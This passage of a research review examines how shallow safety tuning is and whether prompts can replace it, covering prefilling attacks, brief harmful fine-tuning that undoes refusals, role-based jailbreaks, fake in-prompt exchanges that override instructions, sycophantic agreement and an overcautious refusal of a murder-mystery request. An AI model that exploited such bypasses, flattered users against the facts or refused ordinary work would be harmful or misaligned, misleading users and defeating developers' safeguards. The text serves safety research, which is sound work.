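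"Cannot" is the clearest case of a token that affects more than style. Lin and colleagues list it as stylistic, but an answer that starts with "I cannot" has very different content from one that starts with "I can."

### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied how much of a refusal depends on its opening. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the base and tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's open model, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and its tuned version to none. For Gemma, the rate was 85.4% before tuning and 2.1% after. Llama 2's tuned version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

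The researchers then supplied the start of the base models' answers. After the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama 2's base model produced harmful text 2.1% of the time and Gemma's 1.0%. After "I apologize" alone, the rate was about 14% for both. It makes sense that the longer opening led to so little harmful text, because people who write it rarely go on to give the instructions, and base models are trained on many examples of that.

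The base model can therefore already continue a refusal, but it mostly lacks the link between a dangerous request and the opening of a refusal. In this experiment the researchers supplied that link by using only harmful requests and starting every answer with the same words. If they had started the answer to a recipe request with those words, the base model would presumably have refused that too. Tuning has to teach the model when to refuse, and the number of changed tokens doesn't measure how hard that is to learn.

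Qi and colleagues also measured how far the tuned models' predictions diverge from the base models' along the text of a harmful answer. This complements the token-shift test, because here both models continue text that the tuned model would hardly ever write. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. A little probability theory shows why this is enough to make a model look safe. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

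P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

If tuning pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor hasn't changed.

The second factor matters once the model gets past the opening of its answer. When an answer already contained 5 tokens of harmful compliance, the tuned Llama 2 continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Further training can also undo the tuned opening. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. A small change to those tokens can therefore determine the whole answer and still be easy to remove.

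The usual training methods seem to produce this weakness. In SFT, nobody writes examples in which the assistant starts explaining how to commit a crime and then stops. In RLHF, the model is rewarded only for answers it generates, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so the training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

To test whether refusals have to be shallow, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on 256 artificial examples that teach it to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. In half of the training samples drawn from these examples, the refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, often in mid-sentence. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. Harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and from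 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given 40. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new version was still vulnerable to an attack that searches automatically for a misleading suffix, failing on 18% to 19% of requests.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for preference tuning. Averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. The depth of the change therefore depends on how developers train, so Lin and colleagues' finding that shifts fade with position partly reflects the tuning methods of 2023.

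Evidently, a tuned model can also recognise harmful text while producing it, which a comparison of output tokens would not show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal states of tuned models partway through harmful answers. At the ordinary tokens of the answer, the internal state gave only a weak sign that the content was harmful. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn produced a clear sign at that marker, and the sign grew clearer the further the answer had gone.

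### Crude changes that produce an assistant

Hewitt and colleagues asked whether the difference between a base model and an assistant is simple, as well as confined to few tokens. They changed base models in ways that seem much too crude to produce an assistant, then checked whether one appeared anyway. A model judge (a language model that grades answers) compared each altered model with the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA's examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

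"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" first trains a model on LIMA's answers with the requests deleted. In another experiment, it trains a model on one narrow task, such as turning titles into poems. It also tests a few hand-written rules without any training.

| Change to the base model | Llama 2 (7B) | OLMo (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained on answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
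| Trained on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | – |

Training on answers without requests could teach the model what a good answer looks like, but not which answer belongs to which request, so the model must have learned that before. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the probabilities that base models gave to a request's real answer and to the answer to another request. Llama 2's base model gave the real answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version did (77.4%). The researchers also checked whether the model could have learned the match from answers that restate the question. A bit under 10% of LIMA's answers do, and removing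 the restatements hardly changed OLMo's win rate.

A base model may be able to match answers to requests and still not answer them, because it gives other continuations a higher probability. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model gives a probability of 1 in 100 to more requests of the same kind, 1 in a million to a good recipe, and 1 in a billion to good tax advice. (These numbers are invented.) The recipe is already a thousand times as probable as the tax advice. Now suppose that training makes everything that looks like an assistant's answer 100,000 times as probable, without containing any information about tiramisu or about which answer goes with which request. The recipe rises to about 1 in 10 and overtakes the further requests, while the tax advice rises only to about 1 in 10,000.

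In this experiment, "already there" means that the base model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, though it may still be very unlikely to give that answer.

The narrow tasks are harder to explain this way, because a poem is a bad answer to most requests. Models trained only on poems still gave sensible prose answers to a question about how American states got their names. Models trained on maths problems did too, though they tended to finish with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in their training data do. The models fully adopted the trained format only when a request resembled the training data. Models trained on chess games were the exception and answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because games begin in so few ways that the opening is very easy to learn.

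The hand-written rules most directly test how much a simple change to the base model can do. At every position, the rules multiply the model's probability for each token by a factor, and the results are then rescaled. This is the same kind of reweighting as in ideal RLHF, but applied to single tokens. One rule makes the end-of-answer token steadily more likely as the answer grows. Another lowers the probability of any token that the answer already contains. The third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, whatever the request. Together they raised Llama 2's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%, with the largest drop coming from removing the end-of-answer rule.

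None of the rules depends on what the user wants, and no weights change, so this counts as a decoding method. It gives limited support to the premise that something other than tuning can supply what a base model lacks. The rule-based model lost about three times out of four to a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, a fairly weak opponent even in 2024. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers from the rule-based model and judge only one, an explanation of kickball, to be really good.

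One of the 15 adjustments bears on safety. It makes words like "I", "We" and "Should" less likely, because Llama 2's base model often used them to refuse requests for no good reason. This makes the model more helpful, but it also discourages refusals that are warranted. A win rate on ordinary requests would not measure any resulting harm.

The base models may also have seen instructions during pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data are not public, so Hewitt and colleagues added OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. The results were similar, so hidden instruction data are a less likely explanation, although ordinary web pages contain many questions with answers. Either way, the paper seems right that someone who tunes a base model for one narrow job may get a general chatbot without meaning to, and should test its safety as one.

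### A character found in tuned models and tried on base models

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text to predict the next token. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to examine how models represent the assistant internally and whether base models already contain that representation.

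They worked with three tuned models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They instructed each one to play 275 characters, from editor and jester to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to every character. Averaging a model's activations over a character's answers gave one vector for that character. The models also answered the questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is then

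v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the other characters).

In all three models, this direction was close to the one along which the characters differ most. The assistant was at one end with evaluators, reviewers and consultants, while bards, ghosts and hermits were towards the other.

Lu and colleagues tested what the direction does by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Steering away from the assistant made the tuned models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

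The researchers then used the axes from tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to steer the corresponding base models. Because base models don't take turns in a conversation, the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With more steering towards the assistant, the completions were more often in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and the speakers more often called themselves friendly or kind. Talk of a religious or spiritual purpose became rarer.

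On this evidence, the base models already have a direction that leads to a certain type of helpful person. Lu and colleagues think that tuning builds the assistant out of such human characters and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that pretraining teaches many characters and tuning selects among them.

Lu and colleagues found the direction in tuned models first, so the experiment shows that base models respond to it, but not that they use it much without steering. They also report that the base version of Gemma 2 arranges its characters along nearly the same directions as the tuned version, but they measured this on text that the tuned model had written, which is also a weakness of the token-shift test.

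Labels for internal directions can mislead, too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature of a small Gemma model that seemed to represent the disclaimers an AI makes about itself. Suppressing it at one strength removed the disclaimers but also made the model speak as a collective "we", which would be hard to predict from the label. Lu and colleagues found a consistent trend across steering strengths, so their broad result probably holds. But the label "helpful human" could still mislead, because it summarizes completions that another language model sorted into categories.

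At the level of character, the assistant's manner is hard to separate from its values. A consultant and a demon differ in what they will agree to do as well as in how they talk. When Lu and colleagues gave the tuned models prompts that use a role to get harmful answers, the prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering the models towards the assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Often the model still engaged with the request but redirected it to something harmless, for example by suggesting a boycott where it had suggested vandalism.

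The tuned models also did not reliably stay in character. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed close to the assistant end of the axis, but they drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. Qwen called one user, whose family was worried about them, "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The further a model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its next answer was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

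Lu and colleagues could reduce the problem without any training. At each step they measured how far the activation h reached along the axis, and if it fell below a floor τ they moved it back up:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

When h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and h is unchanged. Applying this floor at several layers reduced harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Tuning had evidently taught the models to act as the assistant, but not to stay in that role reliably. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could cite this as some support, but it is a problem for users who need the model to remain the assistant. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and Lu and colleagues did not test models with reasoning training, so current products may not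 have the same weakness.

### A bad habit that tuning strengthened

Tuning also brings out some unwanted behavior, such as sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced this behavior to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

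They used multiple-choice science questions that the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user endorses a wrong option. They ran the model on each question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the output of a single attention head from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the correct answer. A value of 0 means the copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference.

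One group of attention heads, in the earlier layers, detects which option the user favours, and another, in later layers, retrieves the answer the model is about to give. On a set of questions that the model had originally answered sycophantically, replacing the output of just four of the early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten most influential late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118). The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, but the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model. So tuning barely changed how the model retrieves answers, but made it more sensitive to what the user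 thinks.

The doubling may be slightly exaggerated, because some of the heads that are strongest in the tuned model will rank that high partly by chance and will look weaker in any other model. Across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for every increase of 1 in the base model, which is a more cautious estimate. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the prompts could not be identical. Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is" with "The answer is" for both models, because it is unclear who "I" refers to in a base model, but only the tuned model's prompts used a chat format.

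This is the most literal case of a behavior being "already there" before tuning, since the same components do the same job in the base model and the tuned one. When a base model reads a page that states "The answer is (B)" and then has to complete the same sentence, B is a sensible prediction, because documents don't usually contradict themselves from one line to the next. In an assistant, the same tendency means telling users they are right when they are wrong. Tuning strengthened the tendency and moved it from text prediction, where it was reasonable, to a setting where it does harm.

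## Replacing tuning with a prompt

If a base model already has most of the abilities an assistant needs, a prompt or a decoding method might be enough to bring them out. This approach is usually called tuning-free alignment. Researchers published several such methods in 2023 with impressive scores, and later experiments have identified which parts of the methods produce those scores.

### Examples picked for each request

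The simplest such prompt is a handful of requests with good answers, followed by the new request. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tried this on the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. The pool of examples held 9,716 requests from a public collection called OpenAssistant, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For every test request, a search program copied the most similar requests and their answers into the prompt, up to 3,000 tokens, which fit 9.4 examples on average.

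GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts with those of DaVinci003. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them. Meta's tuned version of the same model won 84.1%, so the examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Against ChatGPT, a harder opponent, the prompted base model trailed the tuned version by more, winning or drawing 38% of the time compared with 58%.

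Most of the gain didn't depend on finding similar requests, because examples drawn at random still raised the win rate to 62.9%. The older LLaMA, which had room for only 3.2 examples on average, reached 36.7%. Its lower win rate may be due to weaker pretraining or to the shorter prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two.

This set-up still relied partly on tuning, because GPT-3.5, a tuned model, wrote all the example answers. Han also cut off the output as soon as the prompted model started a new question, so the model did not have to end its answers itself.

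Refusals were inconsistent. When asked for a brutal roast with swearing, the base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters politely declined in some samples and insulted the user in others. Han looked up the five most similar requests in the pool and found that GPT-3.5 had refused the first two (one asked for a dirty joke) and answered the other three, which were harmless. This mixture probably gave the model conflicting patterns to follow. A better pool might fix this, but refusals would still depend on which examples the search retrieved.

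### A model that grades its own drafts

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses no examples. The model writes a few tokens, checks whether the text is becoming harmful, and if it is, goes back and tries something else.

At each point in the answer, the model proposes several short continuations. The program explores the one with the highest value of

v + c × p × √N / (1 + n),

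where v is the average grade of the drafts that begin with this continuation, p is the probability the model gives it, n is how often the program has already explored it, and N is the total for all the candidates. The constant c sets how much the program favours continuations it has rarely tried. The same model then reads the draft and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant's response is harmful. "Harmless" earns +1 and "harmful" −1. The model answers twice, with the options swapped, in case it simply likes the letter A. The grade updates v for every piece of text along the path, the program rewinds to the starting point, and the search repeats. After enough rounds, the continuation that the program explored most often becomes part of the answer.

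On a set of sensitive questions from Anthropic, this raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%, as judged by GPT-4, with no loss of helpfulness. The 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 64% to 69%. The smaller model was a poor judge of harmful text, recognising it with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Accuracy was 81% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 98% for the largest Llama 2.

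The quality of the judge also matters for the simpler procedure of drawing many answers and keeping the best. The earlier arithmetic on reweighting covered this procedure but relied on a judge that could always recognise a good answer. Li and colleagues had each model draw 500 answers and select the one it rated best. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmless answers did not change, and the 30-billion-parameter model's rose only from 82% to 88%. If every question had an 82% chance of a harmless answer, two draws would include at least one 97% of the time, so a shortage of draws can hardly be the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the immense number of possible texts. It seems more likely that the models judged their answers badly, perhaps together with some questions that the model nearly always answers harmfully.

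The model supplied the judgment, but researchers decided what it should judge by writing the question about harm, so Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call its capacity for alignment "entirely self-contained". When the researchers set a different goal, the same search raised the share of positive film reviews generated by the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 62% to 82%.

RAIN takes about four times as long as ordinary decoding. To save time, Li and colleagues suggest using it to write training data and then fine-tuning the model on that data, which would bring back the tuning the method was meant to avoid.

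### URIAL and its three examples

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a prompt that stays the same for every request. It starts with a system prompt, a general instruction adapted from the one used with Meta's tuned Llama 2. The system prompt introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, tells the assistant to be helpful, respectful and honest, and allows it to decline controversial topics. Three examples follow, in which the human asks for common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The whole prompt has 671 words, or 1,011 tokens.

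When the example answers were ordinary ones, where the reply about energy might just be "Solar energy, wind energy", people often disliked the base model's output even if it contained no errors. Lin and colleagues therefore rewrote the answers to resemble ChatGPT's. The new answers open with a greeting, move to a numbered list with a topic and details in each item where a list fits, and close with a summary or an offer of further help. Many of the words this style adds, such as "Hello" and "Remember", are tokens that had shifted in the comparison of tuned and base models. The reply about torture refuses, but sympathises with the user and suggests talking to someone they trust or reporting the theft.

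The style of the examples improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers more than their relevance did. Its answers averaged 3.18 out of 5 with plain examples, 3.72 with examples retrieved from a pool of 800,000, and 4.33 with URIAL. This is compatible with Han's finding that similar examples work better than random ones, because all of Han's answers came from one model and had much the same style.

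GPT-4 graded the helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement of answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The last column averages all six grades.

| | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
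| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning on two of the three base models. On the third, the smaller Llama 2, it scored lower, and almost all of the gap came from its safety grade. Across the other five grades, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the tuned model 4.36.

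The two wins were narrow. People compared answers to 100 of the requests. For Mistral, they called 71% of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL's answer in 20%, and preferred the tuned model's in 9%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 75%, 16.5% and 8%. The prompt seems to have been about as good as tuning on these requests, which was already a surprising result in 2023.

Model judges have biases and can overrate a list because it is in the right format. One prompt was a request for a creative twist in a murder mystery. The tuned Llama 2 refused on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause harm or discomfort, which is a failure of tuning. With URIAL, the base model offered ten twists, but the last five are variations on one idea, that the killer is someone previously thought to be something else. In one of these the killer was already a suspect, which is a weak twist. GPT-4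 gave the answer 5 out of 5 for depth and praised its variety.

Safety was the weakest point of an unprompted base model, and URIAL improved it most. Without examples, the larger Llama 2 was more helpful than the smaller one but no safer (1.50 against 1.57), so better pretraining alone had not taught it to refuse. URIAL raised its safety grade to 4.96. The grade still reached 4.88 with a shorter prompt whose only example was the energy one. That example contains no refusal to copy, so the instructions in the system prompt presumably made the difference. The smaller Llama 2 reached 4.97 with eight examples, including an extra one about safety, but its other grades fell slightly.

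These grades are good evidence that a base model can refuse openly harmful requests if the developer tells it to, but weak evidence about what happens when a user argues back. Coding and mathematics were also weak points. Lin and colleagues list both among the tasks that may still need tuning, but some of the weakness probably comes from the base models, since the open models trailed OpenAI's on both, and on science, whether they used URIAL or tuning.

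### What in the prompt does the work

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) investigated which parts of URIAL made it work as well as it did. They used MT-Bench, a test in which every request has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Tuned models beat URIAL on this test in most of the model families they tried.

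Besides the prompt, Lin and colleagues had added a penalty on repeated tokens for base models only, to stop them from repeating themselves. They had used greedy decoding for every model. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B (v0.2) scored 6.61 on the first turn. URIAL raised this to 7.00, and Mistral's own tuned version scored 8.06. A second run of the base model without examples gave 6.52, so differences of about a tenth of a point may be noise in the grading.

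This fits the result by Hewitt and colleagues, whose hand-written rules included a similar penalty. An untuned model evidently gives decent answers much more often if the program picks the model's most likely next token and prevents loops. The prompt also makes the model less sensitive to these settings. With URIAL, the score held up under almost every combination Zhao and colleagues tried, except the most random one. The tuned model did well under all of them.

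Removing the written rules about being helpful and honest had no clear effect on either turn of MT-Bench, while adding examples steadily improved scores on the first. However, MT-Bench does not grade safety, and the results with a single energy example suggest that the rules matter for refusals.

The examples' answers turned out to be more important than their requests. Zhao and colleagues deleted or scrambled parts of URIAL's three examples and measured the first-turn score:

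| Content of the examples | Mistral 7B (v0.2) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The same answers, each with the wrong request | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Requests with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

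Answers alone worked nearly as well as complete examples, which matches what Hewitt and colleagues found when they trained on answers without requests.

Examples that paired requests with the wrong answers were worse than no examples, presumably because they show the model an assistant answering the wrong question. The damage grew with the number of examples. With six, Llama 3.1 scored 7.81 when each answer matched its request and 2.13 when the answers were shifted by one place. Earlier research on classification had found that random labels in the examples do little harm, so models seem to use the prompt differently when following open-ended instructions.

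Zhao and colleagues added more good examples to the prompt, taken from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 varied and difficult requests with answers. The first-turn score rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, although Llama 3.1 had room for more than 200. They suspect that a model can pick up a style of answering from its prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to keep learning from many examples.

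Selecting examples carefully worked better than adding more of them. The team tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. A fifth and sixth example raised it to 7.81, below the tuned version's 8.27. The team chose these examples by how much they improved the MT-Bench score, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of instruction following, the fourth example raised Llama 3.1's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

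### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Comparing a prompt with a developer's official tuned model doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned model has also seen far more data. Zhao and colleagues removed this difference by using the same SkillMix examples both as a prompt and as training data for SFT, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether a prompt can replace tuning.

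On the first turn, prompting and SFT scored almost the same for Mistral with up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. For Llama 3.1, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the prompt's best score. Someone with 20 good examples and no budget for training can therefore do at least as well by putting them in a prompt, at least if users ask only one question.

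SFT clearly outscored prompting on the second turn. The fine-tuned model's scores rose with more examples, while the prompted model's fell below those of the unprompted base model. None of the SkillMix examples contained a follow-up question, so only the fine-tuned model had learned something general enough to carry over to longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely.

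Lin and colleagues print a conversation to show that URIAL can handle several turns. A user asks Llama 2 for a Bloody Mary recipe, then for ways to make the drink more special, and later for a name. The answers are usable, though the model wrongly calls beef broth a "different type of tomato juice". But it opens its second and fourth replies with "Hello!", as if the conversation were just starting. Every example in URIAL begins with a greeting and ends after a single answer.

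Examples with two turns recovered some of the loss. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o extend URIAL's examples with follow-up questions and answers, and then added three two-turn examples from SkillMix under a separate heading. These are the second-turn scores:

| | Mistral 7B (v0.2) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn examples | 5.68 | 6.44 |
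| URIAL with three added two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Official tuned version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompts closed a little under half of the gap between URIAL and the tuned version for Mistral, and a little over half for Llama 3.1. Adding six examples was no better than adding three.

### Reproducing a tuned model's answers

Scores can hide whether a prompted base model gives the same kind of answer as a tuned one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the answers themselves, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and two sets of open-ended questions, 434 on controversial topics and 50 selected from LIMA.

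They first examined whether tuning suppresses useful content, because a tuned model's repeated answers to the same question vary less. They found little sign of this in Llama 2. Most of the content that appeared only in the base model's answers was unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model tended to answer yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. A user would have had to ask the base model several times to collect what the tuned model put in one long answer.

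Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the tuned one. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. If one answer has 60 different stems, another has 50, and 30 occur in both, the score is 30/80, or 0.375. As a baseline, they used the similarity between two of the tuned model's own answers to the same question.

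For each question, Lake and colleagues sampled five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one closest to the tuned model's answer. On the controversial questions, Llama 2 scored 0.11 without examples, 0.24 with URIAL, and 0.26 when URIAL's answers were replaced with ones the tuned model had written. The best prompt scored 0.31, against a reference score of 0.36. On the LIMA questions, it scored 0.33 against 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can already produce but does not extend what it can produce.

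However, the most successful prompt had a large advantage because it included GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question. The base model in effect expanded that summary. This requires some skill, but a developer without a tuned model would not have the summary.

The comparison also favors the base model by setting the best of its five attempts against the average similarity between the tuned model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the base model's five attempts averaged 0.25 even with the summary, which is much further from 0.36. The experiment supports the claim that a base model can produce something close to a tuned answer more than the claim that it does so reliably. Without the summary, URIAL's answers to the controversial questions scored 4.00 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.18 for depth, compared with 4.78 and 4.48 for the tuned model.

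### Newer base models

Since 2024, researchers seem to have added training-free methods faster than they have tested them on new base models. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Prompts such as URIAL act before decoding, RAIN acts during it, and other methods correct the finished text. The survey recommends these techniques for both open and closed models. However, customers of a closed model can usually access only its tuned version, so for them the techniques supplement tuning rather than replace it.

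*RIDE* (2025) continues the work on restyled examples, choosing them by stated principles about what makes an example effective. With its prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B outscored the tuned version on three datasets, and the paper concludes that sufficiently capable base models can do without tuning. But the test used the 2023 version of Mistral, on which URIAL had already beaten tuning. The result is useful confirmation of that earlier finding, but it provides no evidence about stronger models.

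For base models from 2025, the evidence is fragmentary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that one of them, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, is still sensitive to the smallest details of format. It produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat format's special markers, so they switched to a plain instruction to answer the following question. They point out that a prompt with a few examples would have allowed a cleaner comparison with the tuned version, but they did not test one. The short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote for Olmo 3 are more informative, but each handled a single task such as maths, not open conversation.

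Outsiders also can't easily test the most capable base models. Zhao and colleagues needed access through an OpenAI research programme to use the base version of GPT-4. The developers of the leading assistants of 2026 are mostly the only people who can test how well the underlying base models perform when prompted with a page of examples.

### What a prompt costs in use

Alignment prompts used to take up much of a model's context window. URIAL's 1,011 tokens filled a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token window, and Han's examples could fill nearly three-quarters. Longer context windows have largely solved this problem. URIAL's prompt fills about 3% of the 32,000 tokens available to the newer Mistral 7B and less than 1% of Llama 3.1's 128,000.

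Because URIAL is the same for every request, a server can save processing time by caching it, which means computing the model's internal values for the prompt once and reusing them. Lin and colleagues count this as a major advantage over retrieved examples, which change with each request and need fresh computation. The cached values still take up memory, and the model still has to process them for each new token.

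Prompting is well worth using for some purposes despite these drawbacks. Lin and colleagues recommend it for following pretraining, because a laboratory can test a half-trained base model every week without tuning it each time. Han points out that a company can use one set of weights to serve customers who want different styles, even in the same batch of requests. Developers can also read the examples in the prompt, so if they dislike an answer, they can look for the example that might have caused it.

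Long conversations are harder to handle with a prompt. The usual method is to append each exchange to the prompt, so that the model treats the conversation so far as further examples. After twenty turns, most of the examples in the prompt come from the conversation itself, including any poor answers the model gave early on.

The same mechanism can let a user override the developer's instructions. A base model receives the system prompt and the user's message as a single document, and nothing in its training ranks one above the other. A user can type several invented exchanges in which the assistant explains how to rob a house, and then ask a similar question. The experiments above were not designed to test this, but they suggest it would often work. Han's models sometimes refused and sometimes complied when their examples were mixed, and in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a few misleading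 examples made models score well below their unprompted results. Stripping the prompt's headings from user messages would not fully solve the problem, because users can write persuasive examples without them.

Users can also talk tuned models out of refusals, so tuning doesn't remove this weakness. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, it matters whether the refusals come from tuning or from a prompt. Anyone who downloads a base model can leave out the prompt, whereas undoing a tuned model's refusals takes at least the brief further training that Qi and colleagues used.

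## Whether stronger base models need less tuning

Part of the case against tuning is a prediction that it will add less as pretraining improves. A developer can improve pretraining by giving the model more parameters, training it on more text, or choosing better text. Most new base models combine all three, so it is hard to tell which one matters, and the few experiments that vary one at a time have not all given the same result.

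The prediction that stronger base models need less tuning holds only if the gap in answer quality between the prompted and tuned versions shrinks as base models get stronger. The same prompt may well get better answers from a stronger base model, but tuning may also work better on that model. If both improve by the same amount, the user still loses as much by skipping tuning.

### One prompt at seven model sizes

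The cleanest evidence on the effect of parameter count predates ChatGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained seven models at Anthropic with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each trained on 400 billion tokens from the same mix of text, so only the size varied. They prompted the models with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before any of the tests existed.

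The team then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They took a model to prefer the answer a with the higher value of

log [P(a | q) / P(a)],

which measures how much the question q raises the probability of that answer. (Comparing plain probabilities would penalise long answers.) Larger models chose better even without the prompt, and the prompt raised the scores and made them improve faster with size. The gains included the questions about harm, although the assistant in the prompt never refused anything.

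When Askell and colleagues had unprompted models continue sentences from the web, the larger models wrote more toxic text, presumably because a better predictor is also better at continuing a toxic sentence. The prompt asking for good behaviour reduced the toxicity, and after toxic openings it did so more in the larger models.

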